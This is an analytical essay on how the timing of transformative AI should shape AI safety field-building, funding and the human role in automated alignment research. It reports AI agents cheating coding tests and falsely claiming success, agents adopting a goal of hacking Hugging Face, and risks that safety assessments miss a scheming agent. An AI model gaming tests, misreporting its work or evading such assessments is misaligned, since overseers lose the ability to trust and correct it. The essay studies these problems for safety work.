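The authors expect the future to go better if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI advice, and because people will understand the problems better by then. The future looks worse again if it arrives in 2045, because China is more likely to lead by then, and they think extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership. A longer wait also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen first.

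The note's summary gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason early scenarios are worse, but in the table most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows about values and reflection. If those two rows had the same figures in both years, the advantage of 2035 would fall to 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Some of the effect on values comes from power concentration, because a hundred rulers would be bad in much the same way as twenty. But the authors call several of their numbers in these rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. They also admit that on a different day they might have ranked the 2027 future highest. Their argument that the calculation should include the value of the future is more durable than these estimates.

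### Researchers and funders

Suppose someone could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI automates its own research in 2035. By this estimate, they have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would exceed that threshold, and they recommend that such people concentrate on short timelines. The early scenario has more risk to remove and fewer people working to remove it. Many members of the safety community also work at or with today's leading AI companies, an advantage they could lose if a government took over development or if China moved ahead.

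MacAskill and Taylor reach a different conclusion about money, advising funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. If AI arrives by the end of 2027, the shortage will be of people, since new organisations cannot usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before then. Longer timelines leave time to build organisations that can. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI research labour while people still control the systems. Once an AI system can do a particular safety job, funders could run as many copies as they could afford, without recruiting anyone.

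They tentatively favour still later dates, around 2045, for work that improves the future if people keep control. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think takeover is less likely when there has been more time to prepare. One reason to favour earlier dates is that today's models learn from human text and so acquire a good understanding of human values, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them.

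Most field-building decisions involve both money and experienced people, so both parts of Forethought's reasoning apply. A foundation that pays for doctoral places has, on that reasoning, no special reason to favour scenarios where AI arrives in 2027. But the senior researcher who would supervise those students is the kind of person who, by the same reasoning, should work on short timelines. Even if the two agree about when AI will arrive and how much value a doctoral programme would retain if AI came first, the foundation could be right to fund the programme and the researcher right to decline to supervise.

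According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says staff time is the main limit on its own growth. But it thinks money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is compatible with Forethought's advice, because a funder that expects its money to do the most good in 2035 may still have to fund organisations now so that they can spend it well then.

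Coefficient Giving also uses the division of labour that Ord recommends. One team plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams each cover a subject and allow for a range of arrival dates. Some of its field-building is also fast. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Recruiting people who already have a doctorate avoids most of the usual lag.

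In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how quickly funders should spend their capital. They tentatively concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%, compared with at most 3% at the time. Yet in most of the cases they tried, the best schedule was only 5 to 15% better than spending just the interest. If that is roughly right, a funder who is unsure when transformative AI will arrive would lose little by getting the pace somewhat wrong. The model only covers how fast to spend, so it does not show that a funder would lose as little by choosing the wrong kind of project.

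### Why community building cannot wait

Another reason to start with early scenarios, Delaney argues, is that it keeps options open. People who prepare for early arrival will have time to make a new plan if they turn out to be wrong, whereas those who prepare for late arrival may not. A community could therefore put all its effort into short timelines until, say, 2030, and turn to long ones if nothing decisive has happened by then.

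This works for projects that lose little by starting later, such as a policy paper on the labour market of 2040. As Delaney acknowledges, community building cannot be put off, because it takes years of sequential work that nobody can rush at the end.

In Forethought's note, MacAskill and Taylor put the growth of effective altruism at 10 to 25% a year. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the AI safety community, so its growth rates give an idea of how a delay would affect the field's size. A group that starts three years late and then grows at 25% a year is about half as large on any later date as it would have been if it had started on time. At 10% a year, it is about three quarters as large. A group that starts late might partly make up for this by growing faster, since public concern and funding would probably be higher. But more funding would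 not provide supervisors with ten years' experience unless their training had begun ten years earlier.

The option-value argument justifies postponing many long-term projects, but it is a weak reason to postpone the slowest field-building. It also depends on the community noticing in time that it should switch to long-term work. In 2030 there might well be another forecast that AI will automate its own research within two years, and if the community always prepares only for the next two years, it will never start ten-year projects.

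Delaney also gives reasons on both sides. People can predict more about an early arrival, including which companies will build the systems and roughly how, so plans for it are more likely to fit what happens. But many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later, and some international agreements have to be built step by step. Anyone who thinks the current US administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation may also do better to plan for its successors. Delaney thinks people at AI companies and in key government roles should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities.

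On balance, Delaney leans towards early scenarios and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. On Ord's distribution that date is around 2033, so a five-year project begun now would finish in time. The distribution Kokotajlo gave in March puts it in early 2029, so the same project would finish nearly three years too late. Delaney offers this rule as a simplification and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across every possible arrival date.

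### Adding leverage to the break-even calculation

Let w be the leverage of effort when AI arrives before the slow project pays off, relative to its leverage when AI arrives later. A fast project that does one unit of good in late scenarios does w units in early ones, so its expected value is p·w + 1 − p. A slow project that is A times as good delivers A if AI comes late. If AI comes early it delivers only its retained share, which the higher leverage also multiplies, giving A·w·r. The two projects have equal expected value when

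A = (p·w + 1 − p) / (1 − p + p·w·r).

If w is 1, this is the same as the earlier break-even calculation. With w = 2, p = 0.2 and r = 0, the top of the fraction is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the bottom is 0.8, so the slow project must be 1.5 times as good as the fast one. Raising p to 0.6 makes the top 1.6 and the bottom 0.4, so the slow project must be four times as good. If it also keeps 30% of its value (r = 0.3), the bottom rises to 0.76 and the slow project must be about 2.1 times as good.

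| Chance that AI arrives first (p) | Retained share (r) | Requirement if w = 0.5 | Requirement if w = 1 | Requirement if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.5 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Leverage matters little to someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely. When r is zero, the requirement is 1 + w·p/(1 − p), so leverage multiplies the odds of early arrival. At Ord's probability of 0.2, those odds are 1 to 4, and doubling the weight on early scenarios raises the requirement only from 1.25 to 1.5, which a good slow project can still meet. At a probability of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, and the same doubling raises the requirement from 10 to 19, which hardly any project can meet.

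The effect is limited if the slow project retains some of its value. However large w becomes, a project that keeps 30% of its value never has to be more than about 3.3 times as good as the fast one, the same cap as before. A defender of slow field-building who can show that it retains 30% therefore does not need to win the argument about leverage. The formula assumes that the surviving part of the slow project benefits from the higher leverage as much as fast work does. That seems reasonable for a student who leaves a doctorate halfway to join a safety team, but less so for a half-written book.

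Ord's multiplier for present neglect applies to fast work whether AI comes early or late, while w applies only to early scenarios. Using both can count neglect twice unless they represent different effects.

A weight of 2 is only an illustration, and it is a fairly high bar for work on reducing takeover risk. If the future is worth 30 to 50% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 ones, w reaches 2 only if a person can reduce takeover risk about 2.6 to 3 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. But late arrival could also mean 2045. If the late scenarios are split evenly between 2035 and 2045, the future is worth about 3% more in them than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and 26% more on MacAskill's, so the person would need to reduce risk about 2.1 to 2.5 times as much.

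### Where the disagreement lies

Both sides mostly accept that early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people will have prepared for it. They can disagree about how good the future would be after an early arrival, but on Forethought's estimates that changes w by a third at most. w depends much more on whether people can still affect the outcome if AI comes early. If having a few monitoring techniques ready in time would determine whether the first automated researchers stay under control, w could be 5 or more for the people able to build those techniques. If instead companies would race through takeoff in a few months and ignore outside advice, w could be close to zero for almost everyone outside them, however neglected the problem was.

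MacAskill and Taylor say that some people plausibly meet the threshold, but they do not estimate how much anyone could reduce the risk in either scenario. The case for giving early arrival extra weight therefore depends on a judgement about tractability that nobody has yet supported with numbers. That judgement is most credible for people who already have the skills and access to act within a year.

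## Unfinished research as instructions for AI researchers

The break-even calculations don't settle how much value a slow project keeps if transformative AI arrives before the project is finished. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) argues that even the slowest theoretical work keeps some value. Suppose a line of research would take people decades to finish, and AI systems that can do research arrive in two years. Those systems might finish it, and people can direct them better if they have already worked out what the problem is and which approaches look promising. Without that groundwork, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' judgement about what to pursue.

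Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs and to make decisions. It has few uses so far, so people who expect AI soon tend to drop it first. Nesov thinks they shouldn't, even if AI does arrive soon.

The argument has three main premises:

1. AI systems will be able to continue the research, and people will be able to trust them with it.
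2. How well people can direct those systems depends on how well people already understand the research.
3. Someone with access to capable systems will choose to run them on it.

Nesov's point in the second premise is about who chooses the direction of research, not about saving time. Someone who understands a problem can ask for a particular result and notice when the answer doesn't address the problem. If AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, five years of human theory saves them about five weeks. That could matter in a fast takeoff, but it wouldn't justify many careers. Work that cannot be hurried is different. A commenter gives the example of ageing research, which needs data collected over decades.

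### A half-finished theory of agency

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, describes agent foundations work that shows what groundwork can add. A developer who wants to know an AI agent's goals and beliefs might give an AI researcher a bare prompt to find a way of inferring them from the agent's behaviour.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have already proved a theorem about part of this. If an agent keeps making nearly the best choices while an experimenter changes parts of its environment, its choices reveal an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that must choose between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. Say the agent believes that treatment A cures 90% of patients when the variable is 1 and 30% when it is 0, while treatment B cures 50%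 either way. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α and tells the agent so. The agent is indifferent between the treatments when

0.9α + 0.3(1 − α) = 0.5,

which gives α = 1/3. An experimenter who sees the agent switch from B to A at one third, and who knows that it is scored on cures, has learned one equation that its beliefs must satisfy. Further interventions supply the other equations.

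The theorem assumes that the experimenter can learn the agent's exact probability of taking each action, but in practice experimenters see only the actions. Levine therefore asks how many experiments it takes to recover the model to within a given error, and how that number grows as the agent's choices get worse. The problem is well-posed because it specifies the setting and the quantity to find.

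Earlier work also identifies a dead end. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that nobody can infer both an agent's goals and its beliefs from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many pairs of goals and beliefs produce the same behaviour. The bare prompt sets this same inference as the task. A capable AI system would probably find their paper, but researchers leave many failed attempts unpublished, and it can learn of those only if someone writes them down.

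Levine also suggests a test of success. When the environment has only two variables, a researcher can compute exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour. An AI system could check its method against those answers before trying larger cases.

This covers only half of what the developer wanted. The theorem assumes the agent's goal is known, and it does not show whether the agent represents the model internally. Levine describes two possible frameworks for defining goals and beliefs, one from economics and one from neuroscience, but leaves a full definition to future work. In the slide deck *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether agency is a good abstraction for this purpose.

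### Evidence from mathematics

When Nesov wrote, nobody knew whether AI systems could finish research that people had left open for decades. They now can in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

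The October results needed very little direction. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, each published result cost about $1,000 to $11,000.

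This supports the premise that AI can continue the work, but it is a problem for the premise that direction depends on human understanding. If a short statement of the problem was enough, the model didn't need people's partial progress as instructions. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first impressions of the AI proof. It uses a strange new construction, and she still thinks there may be a proof by a more natural route, which the model apparently didn't need.

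Other mathematicians had the opposite experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that the solutions to two very different problems used a favourite technique of his and two papers based on it. The model built on earlier human research, but applied it to problems the researchers had not foreseen, and nobody had written the papers to instruct an AI. This supports publishing research in general more than it supports any particular unfinished agenda.

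People did supply the questions, and one case comes close to what Nesov described. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how, in 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems that Paul Erdős had scattered across more than 1,000 papers. Where Erdős had been ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. AI companies then adopted the list as a benchmark, so Bloom's side project ended up directing a good deal of AI research. One Google DeepMind team tried only the 353 open problems that someone had written in formal logic, and its agent solved nine of them for a few hundred dollars each. It helped that many of the problems are in areas where language models do well.

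The Erdős problems also show that some kinds of background information are more useful than others. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, announced an AI solution to one problem on Christmas morning and learned a few hours later that Erdős had solved it in 1977. With a better record of earlier work, they would have known this beforehand. But they also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they prompted it as though the problem were easier than it was. A long list of failed approaches might have the same effect, although newer models may no longer have this problem.

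### How precisely people have posed safety problems

Most of the eight open problems in Levine's survey are precise enough for an AI system to attempt today. One is based on an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and places the coin at random in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability that a small network, trained to imitate the best play, still moves the wrong way when the coin is not at the right-hand end.

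A solution would be real progress, but a company couldn't use it to determine whether its newest model had learned the goal that its developers intended. The coin game's training is consistent with two goals, but no one can list all the goals consistent with the company model's training. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle the question mathematicians were asking, but a precise safety problem is usually much narrower than the worry behind it, so someone has to judge whether solving it would help. Sometimes even the narrower problem lacks a settled statement. For example, another of Levine's problems, about the stages in which networks learn, includes finding the right definition.

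A misstated problem can also produce a correct answer to the wrong question. In Levine's example, an AI tool produces a valid formal proof of something weaker than its user meant. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether the two match, but safety researchers trying to formalise "deception" would first have to agree on what the word means.

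This is a reason to put more effort into stating problems. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment and control research, hopes that formalising intuitive ideas about AI security will make intractable problems approachable, as the concept of entropy did for information theory.

However, AI systems have also started to state problems. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable, wrote about 200 pages of open safety problems while Levine slept. Levine then had an OpenAI model check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and used those that passed to start a public collection. Several of the problems in the survey extend theorems that people had already proved, so earlier human work still mattered. But people may soon be more useful for choosing problems than for writing them.

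### How much of the value survives

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on Nesov's post, accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guesses, without giving a calculation, that short timelines make long-horizon research ten times less useful. If this means that a slow project keeps a tenth of its value when AI arrives early, the estimate is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the probability of early arrival is 0.9 and effort has equal leverage whenever AI arrives. A slow project must then be about 5.3 times as good as a fast one, compared with ten times if it keeps no value. At a probability of 0.6, the requirement falls only from 2.5 times to about 2.2. Keeping a small share of the value therefore matters most to the people who are most confident that AI will come soon. It does not address Charbel-Raphaël's main worry, which is that the same hours could go to more urgent safety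 work.

Charbel-Raphaël also warns that passing on a mistaken research agenda could entrench bad ideas. AI systems can catch some mistakes. The model that checked Levine's problems found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof about when programs that read each other's code will cooperate, and Critch then corrected the theorem. But checking proofs cannot show whether researchers chose the wrong subject. If it is a mistake to model AI systems as maximising a fixed goal, AI researchers could prove hundreds of valid theorems about such systems without making anything safer. Charbel-Raphaël suggests giving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. Researchers could also record their doubts about an agenda along with its results.

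Charbel-Raphaël's last objection is that theorists may like this argument because it excuses them from changing what they do. That may be true, and it's a reason to ask for evidence. Neither Nesov nor Charbel-Raphaël cites a direct test, which would give the same AI system a safety problem with and without the human groundwork and have experts compare the results.

Other commenters doubt that AI systems capable of this research will be trustworthy enough to do it. One reply was that existing systems were not very agentic, but that was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent gave them that goal. The mathematical results show that people can get useful theoretical work from AI systems despite such incidents, at least where a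 computer can check the answer.

### Who would run the research

Nikola Jurkovic argued in the same discussion that AI systems will pursue a research direction only if the leaders of AI companies approve it or defer to AI systems that do. On this view, researchers should focus on making their direction credible, because otherwise their work will probably have no effect. John Wentworth replied that no company has a large lead or keeps its best models private for long, so outsiders can run the research themselves and should learn to use AI researchers well.

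Lucas Teixeira objected that companies control the computing power and would keep most of it for their own projects once AI could automate research, so alignment would still fall behind. Wentworth doubted that computing power limits alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if the models became too dangerous to sell or more profitable to keep. Even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders far behind if progress were accelerating.

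Events so far have mostly supported Wentworth's view. According to Quanta Magazine, most of the early AI solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. From May 2026, companies' internal models solved the most important problems, but companies have sometimes released those models soon afterwards. OpenAI announced results from its unreleased Astra model on 1 August, and by mid-September Levine was using GPT-6 Astra to revise the survey. A small research group can also afford theoretical work, at a few thousand dollars per result.

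Outsiders have a much harder time running experiments that involve training large models or examining unreleased ones. And no matter who solves a safety problem, the companies still have to use the solution. Jurkovic's advice about credibility therefore still applies to getting companies to use solutions, even if Wentworth is right about the research.

### Which people to recruit

If the lasting value of unfinished research is in its problem statements, field-builders should favour people who state problems well over people who would carry out the work. Jurkovic similarly recommends delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier. Nesov's argument gives almost no support to programmes that train people to run standard experiments, because AI systems will probably soon run those experiments.

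Learning to state good problems usually takes years of research, so the argument favours one of the slowest skills to teach. Recruiting people who already have it avoids much of the delay. Levine wrote the survey's problems for working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, and notes that defining what a system should do also requires philosophers and economists. Kumar's *contributing to an open problems list* (2025) describes researchers already gathering problems for a conference on alignment theory. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* describes a project to write safety results in a form that computers can check, with possible bounties for solutions. There are also courses such as Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, which teaches graduate students to treat questions about oversight and human preferences as mathematics.

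Slow programmes can also ask people to write up their work earlier. A doctoral student who is two years into a thesis when AI overtakes human researchers will have left AI nothing to work from unless they have written something down. A supervisor could ask for a problem statement in the first year, with the definitions, the failed attempts and a test that a solution would have to pass. A larger share of the doctorate's value would then survive if AI came early, and little would be lost if it came late.

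However, the argument does not support training large numbers of people. Bloom's list gave several companies' AI systems problems to work on, and one good list of safety problems could do the same. A few dozen people who can tell which problems matter might supply all the direction AI researchers could use.

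## Human experts to direct and check automated safety research

One defence of field-building is that automated safety research, meaning alignment and safety research carried out largely by AI systems, will make expert human judgement more valuable for some years before making it obsolete. Someone who picks problems for these AI systems also has to judge their answers, which may be the harder job in safety research.

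The reasoning is that speeding up one part of a job makes the other parts matter more. Suppose a safety project takes 90 hours of coding and running experiments, and 10 hours of deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding and experiments 50 times as fast, they take 1.8 hours, and the deciding grows from 10% of the project's time to about 85%. Speeding up the experiments further would then save little time, while a second person who could make the decisions well would nearly double what the team gets done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same effect inside the company, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

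This justifies training people now only if judgement stays hard to automate for some years, trained people are good at it, and they would be ready in time.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong

The most detailed account of what these people would have to judge comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) starts from a plan that several researchers have proposed. A company builds AI agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirms that they are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). People and agents then work out together how to align a slightly more capable generation. If the evidence looks good, the company deploys that generation, which helps align the next one, and people delegate more of the research each time.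 Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people pass primary responsibility for safety research to AI systems, a step called handover.

Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The plan succeeds only if this estimate is both reassuring and well calibrated. If the new agent will also do alignment research, the assessment must cover how well people can judge that research.

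Bowkis and colleagues expect that the assessment could be confidently wrong even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, because producing it involves hard-to-supervise tasks. These tasks have no clear test of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph also lacks a precise test, but people are good at it, so it is easy to supervise.

One hard-to-supervise task is judging how much an experiment reveals about the system a company wants to deploy. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

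Another is combining many results into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new agent is scheming. Each paper describes a test that an agent always passes if it isn't scheming and passes half the time if it is. The new agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more tests based on the same theory would barely lower it.

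Each of those papers could be correct given its assumptions. To avoid the mistake, someone has to notice what the papers have in common and doubt it.

Science usually recovers from misjudgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that many nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Michelson and Morley's measurements in 1887 and then Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the idea. But a company that makes a comparable mistake about a powerful AI may deploy the system before anyone finds the error.

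### Why errors in AI research are harder to spot

Human alignment research contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI systems' errors harder to catch.

1. Training rewards research that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that those judges miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes that people would not make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
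3. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their papers are likely to share blind spots as well.
4. Agents can produce far more research than people. A larger body of evidence can hide more complicated connections between results, and reviewers may have to rush.
5. Solutions for superhuman systems may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

The first and third reasons already apply to current systems, while the fifth is speculative. If the fifth holds for the arguments that matter most, training more human experts will not help much with those arguments. The first reason means that experts can do useful work early on, because agents that learn from an expert's feedback should make fewer of the mistakes that the expert can recognise.

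People can still catch many errors easily. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples (both models are from the first half of 2026). Developers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks had no honest solution. Nobody has a similar known answer to check against when testing whether a new agent is scheming.

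### How the human role changes as automation grows

In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents improve scores on alignment tests, build new test environments and monitor other models. People set the targets and decide whether a method has made a model safer or only raised its score. They also combine the evidence into an assessment, which could be as informal as a survey of research staff. Such a survey would be a weak basis for a decision. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

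Later, agents invent new measures of alignment, propose research directions and draft the assessments themselves. People evaluate their work and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. Mistakes at this stage do more damage, because a flawed measure affects every later result that agents optimise against it.

The early stage can use many working researchers who know particular methods well enough to notice when an experiment is misleading. The later stage probably needs far fewer people, but they must be able to assess a whole field.

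The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because he thinks some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. The easiest kind has a single number to improve. What he calls normal science is harder to evaluate, though experiments or mathematics can settle most disputes. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people have to judge it mainly by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first. People could then use huge amounts of it to improve their evaluation methods, for example by studying when a model that behaves well on tasks they can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

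Carlsmith's first goal is AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", after which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the research's safety or quality. People could still contribute to safety without slowing the research down by letting an automated project run, evaluating the work as it appears and intervening only when they find a problem.

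He also says experts could help before then with a shortage in alignment, a young field with few examples of good research and few people qualified to give feedback on new work. AI systems may need both examples and feedback to learn to do alignment research. Experts' judgements could therefore become training data, which would remain useful after the experts were no longer the better judges.

### Outsourcing what nobody understands

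In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) makes a stronger claim about human expertise. He thinks that when people ask AI to solve alignment, their own ignorance will limit the results more than any weakness in the AI. He expects them to be like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client understands too little to see that the request is impossible.

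He has two main reasons. People who don't understand a field struggle to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, so they would also struggle to train an AI to behave like the real expert. And if they can't recognise a failure, they can't learn from it and try again. He advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment over to AI to become more of an expert in alignment first, concentrating on the problems that smarter-than-human systems would raise.

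Wentworth adds that partial understanding still helps, since a client who knows somewhat more is usually better off than one who knows less. If so, a doctoral student whom AI overtakes halfway through the degree can already judge automated safety research better than a beginner can. That is useful if the student can get a job that involves checking such research.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post objects that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else, and markets for ideas would hardly work. The reviewer thinks a cautious developer could benefit somewhat from outsourcing by moving one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal, but worries that a reckless one would ask its AI for a plan and get a reckless plan.

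Which of them is right depends on the task. A computer can check a proof, but not whether the theorem matters for safety. Carlsmith hopes that AI assistants will help people evaluate harder work, but doubts they would enable typical online crowd workers to evaluate new string theory research. If he is right, AI assistance makes a reviewer's existing expertise more useful but can't fully replace it.

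Bowkis and colleagues are less confident in human expertise than Wentworth is. They think companies could improve review by choosing and training reviewers carefully, but probably not by enough, because human judgement has fundamental limits. They want researchers to find ways to train agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. One possibility is to train agents on easier tasks and show that the skill carries over. Another is scalable oversight, in which people use AI to break a hard question into smaller ones that they can judge. Neither works well enough yet. This supports recruiting people who can do that research soon, but it is a weaker argument for a large profession of reviewers.

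### How much direction AI research needs today

Three companies have published figures on how much of their research AI carries out, and people still direct most of it. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in October. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Very little of what those agents wrote was high-level planning.

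These figures are hard to compare. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and Google DeepMind counted code changes, which are much smaller than research projects. None of the three figures separates safety research from research that makes models more capable.

These estimates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's estimate for February was under 1%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although they failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Agents have also begun choosing experiments, which is part of the work that was supposed to be left to humans. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the same month Google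 DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said agents now control a share of the company's computing power and decide which experiments to run with it.

Some direct evidence suggests that human expertise makes AI more productive. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This is a correlation, and it may arise because experts bring bigger jobs. The finding is also about how much work Claude does, whereas a safety reviewer's main task is to notice when finished work is wrong.

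### Can AI systems judge research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI systems choose experiments as well as people do. Its eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The person or model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes all the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

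Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared every model with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt to reach a given score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

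The comparison is with the best of about three people on each task, not the best of all 24. Even so, the result seriously challenges the claim that designing experiments will remain a human speciality. People's ideas were not more original either. Jaffe and Sherburn found that no submission, human or AI, had a structural component new to the literature.

The experts' one advantage was in telling real improvements from noise. Those who did best first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result would hold. Reviewers need the habit of checking for chance results, but developers could probably teach it to a model fairly soon.

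The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a second measurement, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The rise is more informative than the 64% because the design favours Claude. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and the judge was another copy of Claude that could see how things turned out.

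*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. They could settle these disagreements by redoing the calculations. If a reviewer and an AI disagreed about whether an experiment was relevant to scheming, there would be no calculation to redo, and the reviewer might wrongly overrule the AI.

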